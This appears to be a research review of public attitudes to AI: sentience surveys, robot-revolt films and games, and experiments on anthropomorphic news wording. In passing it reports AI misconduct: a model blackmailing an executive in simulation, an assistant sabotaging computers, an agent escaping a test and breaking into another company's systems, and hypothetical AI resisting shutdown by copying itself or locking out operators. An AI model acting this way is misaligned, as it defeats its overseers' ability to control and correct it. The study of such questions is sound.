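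Estimates of how many people rule out machine consciousness depend on the question. Caviola says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. But in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, about 38% thought AI could be sentient at some point. In research by Clara Colombatto, 67% of Americans ascribed some consciousness to chatbots. When an interviewer asked Caviola about this result, he replied that someone who is only slightly uncertain will choose a rating just above zero, and that the average rating for ChatGPT in his own study was also just above zero.

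The 67 experts were much less sceptical than the public. They gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds with at least a typical human's capacity for welfare are possible in principle. Caviola acknowledges that people who study digital minds may do so because they already believe in them. He adds that AI researchers whom he and other colleagues recruited through their publications gave similar answers in a separate survey.

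People may also change their minds after living with such machines. Caviola notes that people are bad at predicting how they will feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Will Millership, the other interviewer, suspected that someone who had spent a year becoming attached to Emma would find it harder to shut her down than to squash an ant.

### "It can't feel" and "its feelings count for less"

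A person who always saves the human may think the machine has no feelings to protect, or may think it has feelings that matter less than a human's. Only the second view gives a machine's suffering less weight than equal suffering in a human.

Suppose a person gives probability *p* to the machine having feelings like a human's, and would give those feelings weight *m* if she were certain they existed. If she multiplies the two, her choices reveal only the product, *w* = *p* × *m*. Someone with *p* = 0.01 and *m* = 1 is indifferent between saving one human and saving 100 machines, and so is someone with *p* = 1 and *m* = 0.01. They would make the same choices in every dilemma of this kind, but proof that the machines have such feelings would lead the first person to treat machines and humans equally, while the second person's choices would stay the same.

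The experiments with Emma measured something close to *p*, not *m*. A participant who rated the brain copy zero may believe that only living tissue can produce feelings. She could hold that belief about consciousness and still give equal weight to any suffering that does exist. The AIMS items on substratism also can't distinguish this belief from the view that a machine's suffering matters less.

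If respondents are told to assume that a machine can feel, *p* should equal 1 and their choices should depend only on *m*. The ratings of Emma suggest that this is hard to achieve. Participants learned that every expert considered her conscious, but on average they still rated her below an ant. Some people may also have kept their doubts when Dreksler and colleagues asked them to suppose that an AI had experiences.

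The two views can also influence each other. People who want to use a machine without feeling guilty have a motive to doubt that it can suffer. This could be why participants in the hazardous-work experiment thought the robots less able to comprehend harm, but they may have inferred it from the kind of machine people build for such work. Asking the same people about a robot's feelings before and after they learn its job would help distinguish the two explanations.

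## Films and games about machine revolts: do they change attitudes?

People often blame films for the fear that machines will turn on humanity. The argument is that people see stories of revolt, remember them, apply them to real AI and then form views on policy from them. Ed Finn, who runs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, made a version of this argument in *The New York Times*. He called stories about killer robots "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because stories influence decisions about how AI systems should operate.

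Each step can fail. A viewer might forget the film, or remember it but find it silly. She might also take it seriously and still want her country to build armed robots because she expects its enemies to build them.

### Reminding people of killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, answered Finn with a 2018 survey experiment on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. According to their summary for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public, they showed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, including several about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before the questions about weapons, so the list reminded them of science fiction first, and half answered afterwards. Everyone's answers also gave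 a rough measure of how much science fiction they had watched.

| Comparison | What put people in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, reminded or not | Chance | No significant difference |
| People who had seen many of the films or few | Their own habits | Heavy viewers opposed the weapons more |
| Heavy viewers, reminded or not | Chance | Reminded viewers opposed the weapons more |

Reminding people of films affected only devoted fans, but people who watched more of these films tended to be more opposed whether or not they had been reminded. Young and Carpenter conclude that popular culture may have little effect on most people's views of foreign policy.

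That goes a little too far, because the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 3 or 4 points. With 500 people in each half, the margin of error for a difference on a yes-or-no question is about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.062). Reminding people of a film is also a poor test of what watching it does. Nearly every American adult has heard of *The Terminator*. If it changed how they think about armed robots decades ago, it did so in both halves of the sample, and mentioning it again would make no difference.

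The result for fans is also uncertain. If they made up a tenth of the sample, the experiment compared about 50 reminded fans with about 50 other fans, and the margin of error would be around 20 points. Statistically significant results from such small groups often exaggerate the true effect. Half the sample also reported their viewing after thinking about autonomous weapons, which could have brought more robot films to mind and changed who counted as a fan.

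The phrase "killer robots" had no effect either. In Carpenter's earlier research, support for a ban also didn't depend on whether the question named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a campaign against "fully autonomous weapons". Carpenter infers that campaigners are channelling a fear people already have. That may be right, but "fully autonomous weapons" also sounds alarming, and some respondents may have pictured the Terminator whichever wording they read.

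People's own explanations are better evidence for her view. Only a few respondents gave science fiction as a reason to oppose letting machines decide whom to kill, and most gave moral or military reasons. People don't always know where their opinions come from, but these respondents also had real weapons to think about. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* reports that the United States, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom already use systems with some autonomy, and that 55% of 1,000 Americans opposed autonomous weapons in an earlier YouGov survey for Carpenter.

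Someone could also oppose these weapons without fearing a rebellion, because they could object even to a robot that kills exactly the people its commander wants dead.

### Which came first, the film or the fear?

People who already distrust machines may choose to watch stories in which machines go wrong, in which case their distrust would explain the viewing. Some other trait, such as an interest in military technology, could also lead people both to watch these films and to form strong opinions about weapons.

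A made-up example shows how large a gap this can produce. Of 1,000 people, half distrusted technology before they saw a robot film. Among the distrustful, 60% watch a lot of science fiction and 70% oppose autonomous weapons. Among the others, 30% watch a lot of science fiction and 40% oppose the weapons. Within each group, heavy and light viewers oppose the weapons at the same rate, so the films have no effect on anyone's opinion.

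| | Distrustful people | Other people | Number opposed | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy viewers | 300 | 150 | 210 + 60 = 270 | 60% |
| Light viewers | 200 | 350 | 140 + 140 = 280 | 51% |

Heavy viewers are 9 points more opposed than light viewers. If a researcher had measured distrust, she could compare heavy and light viewers with similar levels of it, and the gap would disappear. But she can adjust only for traits she measured, and the distrust she measures today may itself come from films people saw years ago.

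In *The Hollywood robot syndrome*, Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016) surveyed 379 older adults, whose average age was 66, and found that remembering more film robots correlated with less anxiety about robots. Penn State's press release, *Hooray for Hollywood robots*, adds that participants listed up to three films, with 160 people naming one, 129 naming two and 90 naming three. These add up to all 379, so the survey had no comparison group of people who couldn't remember any robot film.

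The pattern held whatever the robots were like, and the films people remembered included *The Terminator* as well as *Star Wars*. The survey can't show that remembering more portrayals caused more positive attitudes, although one of the researchers, T. Franklin Waddell, said it "actually led to" them. People who like gadgets probably watch more robot films and remember them better. People who can name three films on request may also have good memories, and feel less daunted by a machine they would have to learn to use.

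The researchers analysed the answers with a structural equation model, which estimates how strongly factors are related, given an assumed order of cause and effect. They assumed that film memories affected anxiety, which in turn affected whether people thought a robot would be useful and wanted one. The model can't establish that this order is right, and the same correlation could arise if being calm makes people remember more films.

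The older adults' anxiety was about using a robot, perhaps one that fetches water or gives reminders about pills. A person could welcome that robot and oppose one that shoots, so the findings about American fans and older adults don't contradict each other.

To avoid self-selection, researchers must assign films to participants. Psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. People who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are than those who saw the control film. Participants with a clearer idea tended to associate such robots more closely with themselves, and those who did so were more open to them. These last two results are correlations among participants' answers rather than differences between the two groups, so they don't show whether the film itself made anyone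 more open to humanoid robots.

### Sixty students who kept mentioning films

Long interviews make it easier to see whether people remember a story of revolt and whether they apply it to real AI. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or technology. They described a very bad and a very good future with AI, however improbable, and separately explained what they expected.

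Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. Only 15 said they liked the genre, so at least 35 of the 50 mentioned it without saying they liked it. Eight students denied that it had influenced them, and seven of them had brought it up unprompted. About a third of the sample used a film as shorthand, like the woman who described her negative future as "Like the Matrix!"

People can evidently absorb a film's story without watching it. One man said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another student knew about machine takeovers from friends and internet jokes. Studies that measure exposure by counting the films people have watched will therefore miss some of it.

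Most students hesitated to apply the story to real AI. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic and six dismissed it entirely, while the typical student thought filmmakers had greatly exaggerated something partly true. Students usually put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Someone who expects a machine revolt that far in the future has little reason to ask for new laws now, even if she can describe the revolt in detail.

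Vicsek and Pinter argue that films affect what people can imagine more than what they expect. Students found a good future much harder to describe than a negative one, and many could describe little beyond robots that cook and clean. More than half said the negative future was easier to talk about. However, the researchers had asked for a *very* negative future, which films readily supply. That may be why fiction came up so often in this study and so rarely when British respondents were asked to describe AI to a friend.

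A few students thought the films' portrayals of AI were so one-sided that they became more positive about it. Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they sound like film plots. If they are right, *The Terminator* might make some viewers less worried about losing control of AI.

Students in the later interviews relied less on films and more on their own experience with ChatGPT and similar tools. This experience made the films look exaggerated to some students, while others wondered what would follow if a chatbot could already talk so fluently. Each period had 30 different students, so part of the change could be due to who took part. The interviews also can't show what students would have believed without films about killer robots.

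The fear of machine revolts is older than cinema. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The social impact of science fiction's images of AI and robots"; Pintér, 2026), a review of research up to 2025, traces these images back to myths and collective fears. Screenwriters may write about machine revolts partly because audiences already find the idea frightening.

Films could also influence policy without changing public opinion, by influencing the small number of people who campaign or negotiate. Surveys of the public would miss such an effect. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, investigated this by interviewing leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observing their events. But campaigners' references to films don't by themselves establish that the films influenced them, since a campaigner who jokes about *The Terminator* may have joined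 the campaign for other reasons.

### *Detroit: Become Human*

In the 2018 video game *Detroit: Become Human*, the player controls three androids, whereas in most stories of revolt the audience watches people fight machines. The game is set in 2038, when people buy androids to clean, look after children and do police work. Some androids begin to feel and to disobey. The player's characters include Markus, who leads the movement for android freedom, and Connor, who hunts rebels for the police. As Markus, the player can choose peaceful or violent protest, and in one march decides whether the crowd chants "We Are People!" or "No More Slavery!" By January 2023 the game had sold more than 8 million copies.

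In "I Don't Want To Shoot The Android", Cayley MacArthur, Katja Rogers, Lennart Nacke and their colleagues examined how players reasoned about moral decisions in games and whether they connected their choices with real-life values. Players used their real-world morals to decide, according to the University of Waterloo's *Real-Life Morals in Gaming* (2022).

This finding is about the attitudes players already have, whereas the common claim is that fiction changes attitudes. A player who spares androids because she already thinks cruelty is wrong may finish the game with the opinions she started with. A comparison that found fans of *Detroit* more sympathetic to AI than other people would have the same problem as one involving heavy viewers of science fiction.

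Players can have strategic as well as moral reasons to spare an android. *But They're My Avatar* (2020) interviewed players of *Detroit* about their decisions and how attached they felt to the androids they controlled. Two themes stood out, the characters' emotions (or lack of them) and strategy. The game tracks the fictional public's opinion of androids, which peaceful protest generally improves. A player who keeps the march peaceful may think violence is wrong, or may just want the public on her side for the ending.

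*Kill or Spare* reports a laboratory experiment in which 101 people played four chapters for about 55 minutes and faced up to 13 moral decisions. Before play began, the researchers assigned each player to a character presented as moral, a character presented as immoral, or no such framing. Some players had to decide under time pressure. Players generally preferred the moral option. This fits the idea that they use their ordinary values, but it is only limited evidence about how people treat androids in particular, because players may behave just as well towards human characters.

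The game's design also limits what we can learn from players' choices. *How decisive are you while playing a video game?* (2025) argues that *Detroit* steers players towards predetermined outcomes while appearing to offer free moral decisions. The androids have human faces and visible feelings, and the story leaves no serious doubt that they are conscious. Players therefore never face the question of whether there is anyone there to hurt, which troubled people in the experiments on harming a chatbot and on Emma, the imaginary colleague who turns out to be an AI.

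To find out whether *Detroit* changes attitudes, researchers would have to measure people's views of real AI, randomly assign them to play *Detroit* or a game without androids, and measure their views again some weeks later. It would also help to assign some players to lead a peaceful revolt and others a violent one. Ladak and colleagues cite research by Swiderska and Küster in which people thought that robots with good intentions were more capable of experience than robots with bad or neutral intentions. So although the androids revolt because of their feelings, players who lead a violent revolt might come away thinking that androids feel less.

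### Rebels with a grievance

Robots have been sympathetic characters since the word "robot" first appeared, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* Čapek took the word from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots are made of artificial flesh and look like people, and a factory sells them as cheap workers. Early in the play, a young woman arrives on behalf of a League of Humanity that wants to free them. The robots later kill nearly everyone, but the play ends with two of them falling in love, each offering to die in the other's place. The last man alive sends them off as a new Adam and Eve. An audience can be horrified by the massacre and still be glad that these two survive.

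Later stories repeat this mixture. In *Blade Runner* (1982), manufactured workers with four-year lifespans return to Earth to demand more life. Their leader murders his designer, then rescues the policeman sent to kill him. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot escapes from the inventor who keeps her locked up and abandons the young man who helped her, leaving him trapped in the house. *Bicentennial Man* (1999) has sympathy without revolt, as its robot spends two centuries seeking legal recognition as a human.

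Stories about machine revolts could make viewers both more afraid of machines and more concerned for their welfare, as happened when people read about Corion, the autonomous fictional assistant. A survey with a single scale from concerned to excited can't detect both effects, and they might cancel out in an overall rating of AI. Young and Carpenter asked about opposition to weapons, so their questions would not have shown whether a film made people feel sorry for robots.

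The older adults in the American survey did not show this mixture. Those who felt more sympathy for a robot they remembered, such as the one in *WALL-E*, tended to be less anxious about robots. But WALL-E threatens nobody, and viewers of *Ex Machina* may feel sorry for its robot yet still be very reluctant to live with her.

### Would a mistreated AI be justified in resisting?

*R.U.R.* and *Detroit* both raise the question of whether the machines are right to revolt. The polls and experiments described so far did not include this question. Pollsters have asked whether an uprising is likely and how worrying it would be, but a person could find a revolt terrifying and still think the machines had good reason for it.

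Answers to other questions are mixed. The wide support for protecting sentient AIs from sadists might suggest some sympathy for an AI that protected itself, but most Americans also wanted AI to be subservient. The experiment in which an AI assistant sabotaged computers doesn't help much, because the assistant's colleagues had not provoked it.

Fiction might influence these attitudes. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, so the effect was more specific than general pessimism. However, the experiments tested attitudes toward action by people, not machines. A reader who learns from a story that the oppressed are justified in fighting back could apply that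 lesson to androids, or could side with the humans fighting them.

A useful survey would have to distinguish between kinds of resistance, such as refusing an order, copying oneself to another computer, destroying equipment and injuring a guard. Many people who accept a machine refusing an order would reject it injuring a guard. The survey would also have to specify how the machine had been mistreated. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to switch it off, so even a notorious villain could claim self-defence. Few people would accept that as a reason for starting a nuclear war, but some might accept it as a reason for locking the operators out.

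Researchers could ask half the sample about an AI that feels pain and the other half about a human prisoner who suffers the same treatment. If most people say the human may break a guard's arm to escape but the AI may not, they might give the AI's suffering less weight. They might also fear what an escaped AI would do next. Repeating the question with an AI that could do no further harm after escaping would help separate these reasons.

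## Whether the wording of news about AI changes what readers believe

Critics of AI journalism worry that if reporters write that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides", readers will believe it has a mind and then trust or fear it too much. Researchers call wording that gives a machine human traits anthropomorphic language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that critics have largely assumed, without testing, that such language affects readers this way. They ran an experiment to find out whether it does.

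### Two surveys with a packet of reading between them

Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 people in the United States through Prolific. Each person answered a survey, read seven or eight pages of articles about AI, and answered a second survey. Participants took a short quiz after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815.

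The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five packets to read. Two were about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two were about recommendation systems, which suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon. For each technology, one packet used human-like wording and the other gave much the same information in plain wording. The human-like texts used verbs that people associate with human activity and made the AI the one that acts. For example, participants given the human-like LLM packet read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while those given the plain version read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

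The fifth packet contained unedited excerpts about severe risks. They came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn of danger, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

The surveys produced 13 measures, covering who is to blame when AI causes harm, whether AI will replace workers such as doctors and teachers, and the three topics in the table. Those three were measured on five-point scales, with higher scores meaning more fear of losing control, more confidence that testing can make AI safe, and a more positive view of AI's effect on society.

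| Packet | Readers | Losing control, before and after | Change on safety testing | Change on effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs, human-like | 175 | 3.17 → 2.88 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| LLMs, plain | 162 | 3.23 → 2.81 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | 3.19 → 2.44 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | 3.18 → 2.49 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Severe risks | 97 | 3.21 → 3.07 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

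Before reading anything, people in the plain LLM group rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points lower than people in the human-like LLM group. Without the first survey, this gap would have looked like an effect of the wording.

### Wording made little difference

Hou and colleagues estimated the effect of wording by subtracting the average change among readers of plain texts from the average change among readers of human-like texts. For fear of losing control, the difference across both technologies combined was −0.52 − (−0.55) = 0.03 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.14. Human-like wording might therefore have raised this fear slightly, but probably by no more than 0.14 points on a scale four points wide.

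The paper uses Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as likely if wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers assumed. They treated values below 3 as inconclusive. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including losing control, which had a Bayes factor of 7.14. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

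These figures depend on how large an effect the researchers assumed. Under their main assumption, 17 of the 26 comparisons within a single technology favoured no effect. When they assumed effects half as large, only 5 did, and the rest became inconclusive. Hou and colleagues describe the results as generally consistent across these assumptions, which is true in that no comparison clearly favoured an effect under any of them. But the experiment is much better at ruling out moderate effects of wording than small ones.

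One pair of phrases is directly about rebellion. In the human-like LLM packet, a researcher is trying to stop a superintelligence from "going rogue", while in the plain packet he wants to ensure "predictable and reliable outcomes". This edit changes the content as well as the style, because readers of the plain packet never learn that anyone expects a machine to turn on people. That should have made an effect easier to find. However, "going rogue" appears only once in the packet, among dozens of milder words such as "learn" and "understand", so the result is good evidence about the milder words but very weak evidence about "rogue".

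An earlier experiment by Inie and colleagues, which Hou and colleagues cite, also found that describing AI products as human-like made no overall difference to how much people trusted the products.

### The alarming packet did change opinions

A study that finds no effect may be unable to detect one, perhaps because people answer carelessly or don't change their minds within an hour. The packet on severe risks was a check on this. Its readers became less positive about AI's effect on society by 0.40 points (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing by 0.32 points. The other four groups became slightly more positive on both measures, so they differed from the severe-risks group by about half a point on each.

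Hou and colleagues found the alarming packet's effect on fear of losing control inconclusive. They compared each person's answers before and after reading, but the two surveys used different questions. For example, they first asked whether people might rely too much on AI, and later asked whether people might one day be unable to turn it off. Fewer people will agree with the more extreme statement, which probably explains why the score fell in every group, including the one that had just read about blackmail.

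Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same questions in the same order. All five groups started at about 3.2. Readers of the alarming packet ended at 3.07, readers of the LLM packets at about 2.85 and readers of the recommendation packets at about 2.47. The method used above for wording gives a difference of 0.21 points between the alarming packet and the LLM packets, and 0.58 between the alarming packet and the recommendation packets, each with a margin of error of about 0.18. So the alarming packet does seem to have made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been.

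Among people given the neutral packets, those who read about LLMs ended up nearly 0.4 points more worried about losing control than those who read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they saw. Part of this gap may be an artefact. The second survey included the statement that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, and people given either LLM packet had just read that nobody fully understands these models.

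The experiment could therefore detect shifts of a few tenths of a point. Changing an article's topic produced shifts of that size, but changing its verbs did not. The alarming packet may not have created a fear of rebellion in particular, because it also covered AI flooding the internet with false information. Its readers may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. Nobody surveyed them again a week later, so the effect might have disappeared by then.

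The researchers also asked people to describe a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading, and used an AI model to count phrases that described the chatbot in human terms. They report "strong evidence" that the alarming packet led people to use more of these phrases, but the Bayes factor was 2.67, which is inconclusive by their own standard.

### What 38 minutes can't show

Participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, but they had been hearing about AI for years. Almost nine in ten had used a chatbot, and chatbots routinely write "I think" and "I understand". Any effect of that earlier exposure would be present in both groups, as in the experiment that reminded Americans of killer-robot films, and a few pages of plain prose would do little to undo it.

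Small effects could also build up. A shift of 0.05 points would be too small to detect in this experiment but important if every article added another. Later articles may add nothing, though, or readers may stop noticing the metaphor, as most people have with computer "memory". Finding out would take a much longer experiment. Researchers could, for instance, give volunteers a browser extension that rewrites AI news in plain language for half of them, and compare the two groups' attitudes after six months.

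### Headlines about catastrophe

Larger experiments support the finding that content matters. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies conducted in the United States and Britain in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

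Catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, both on five-point scales. On a ten-point scale also used in the third study, the effect was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effect is probably real but small, and it concerns what people think AI could do rather than what they expect it to do.

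Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and they found no consistent sign that it does. Whichever headlines they had seen, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk less about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages describe harms closer to daily life, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, so they have a practical interest in what mobilises people. Mobilising people is also a different aim from changing their beliefs, as illustrated by the voters who expected extinction but didn't call AI a top issue.

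### Hopeful coverage, with more about losing control

If content matters more than wording, readers' beliefs may depend on whether coverage of AI is optimistic or pessimistic. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) paid online workers to rate more than 8,000 paragraphs that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and 2016. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout that period.

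Over the same period, the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. The definition of this fear included "Skynet" scenarios, so it comes close to fear of rebellion. But the collection contained only 231 mentions, an average of fewer than eight a year, and a mention counted if even one of three workers identified it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected did not express that concern. Reddit comments showed a similar rise between 2010 and 2015, which makes the trend more believable.

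Kelley and colleagues cite a second analysis, from before ChatGPT's launch, that did not find news coverage of AI to be negative. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines from before and after the launch, which found that coverage increased and its tone became more negative.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles on each type of AI risk varied between countries, except for privacy and security. Readers in different countries may therefore fear different risks partly because of what they read, though editors may also be responding to what their readers already fear. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports mixed results from earlier research on whether an outlet's politics affect how it presents AI.

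Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analysed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed AI professionals. They describe a continuing dispute over whether AI is a passive tool, a "digital mind" or something in between. Few readers will have seen only one side of it. People also learn about AI outside newspapers. In a survey that Kelley and colleagues cite, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media.

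### How often reporters give AI a mind

Estimates of how often writers describe AI in human terms depend on what researchers count. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) examined 49 articles that BBC News, *The New York Times* and the technology site The Register published in May and June 2023. They labelled each of the 756 sentences that made a claim.

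| Wording | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Not human-like | "We trained the model" | 75.5% |
| Ambiguous | The model "learnt" | 17.2% |
| Explicitly human-like | The model "understands" or "knows" | 7.3% |

Human-like language appeared in 88% of the articles, but only 7.3% of the claims clearly used it. The first figure is high partly because a long article counts even if its only example is one ambiguous word, such as "learnt".

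Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and their colleagues at Iowa State University examined verbs such as "learns" in news writing from around the world. They were surprised to find that reporters did not typically describe AI in human terms, News From The States reports. Even "learns" did not always imply, in context, that AI was like a person. The researchers suggest that future studies test whether rare uses of human terms have an "outsized effect" on readers, according to SciTechDaily.

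The articles from 2023 contained about one explicitly human-like claim each (55 in 49 articles), far fewer than the human-like packets in the wording experiment. Reading those packets in one sitting barely changed readers' beliefs, so a single ordinary article is unlikely to change them. But someone who reads one such article a day would see about 400 of these claims in a year.

### "Rogue" and "scheming"

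Researchers know much less about how often the news describes AI as rebelling, scheming or "going rogue". The 231 mentions that Fast and Horvitz found are the closest thing to a count in these studies, and they end in 2016. Studies that sort articles by type of risk can't provide a count, because they could put a sober explanation of how AI might escape control in the same category as a story about robot overlords.

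Shardlow and colleagues classed 7.3% of the claims in their articles as explicitly human-like. That category presumably includes sentences in which an AI schemes or rebels, but also those in which it merely "writes" or "says" something, so sentences about scheming or rebellion made up at most 7.3% of the claims, and probably far less. One of their examples from the news comes close to scheming, with a system that "lied" about being a robot.

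That limit applies to two months in 2023, and reporters have had much more to describe since the incidents of July 2026. When an agent escapes a test and breaks into another company's computers, "went rogue" partly describes what happened. Replacing it with "produced an unexpected outcome" would remove the human-like wording but also omit the break-in.
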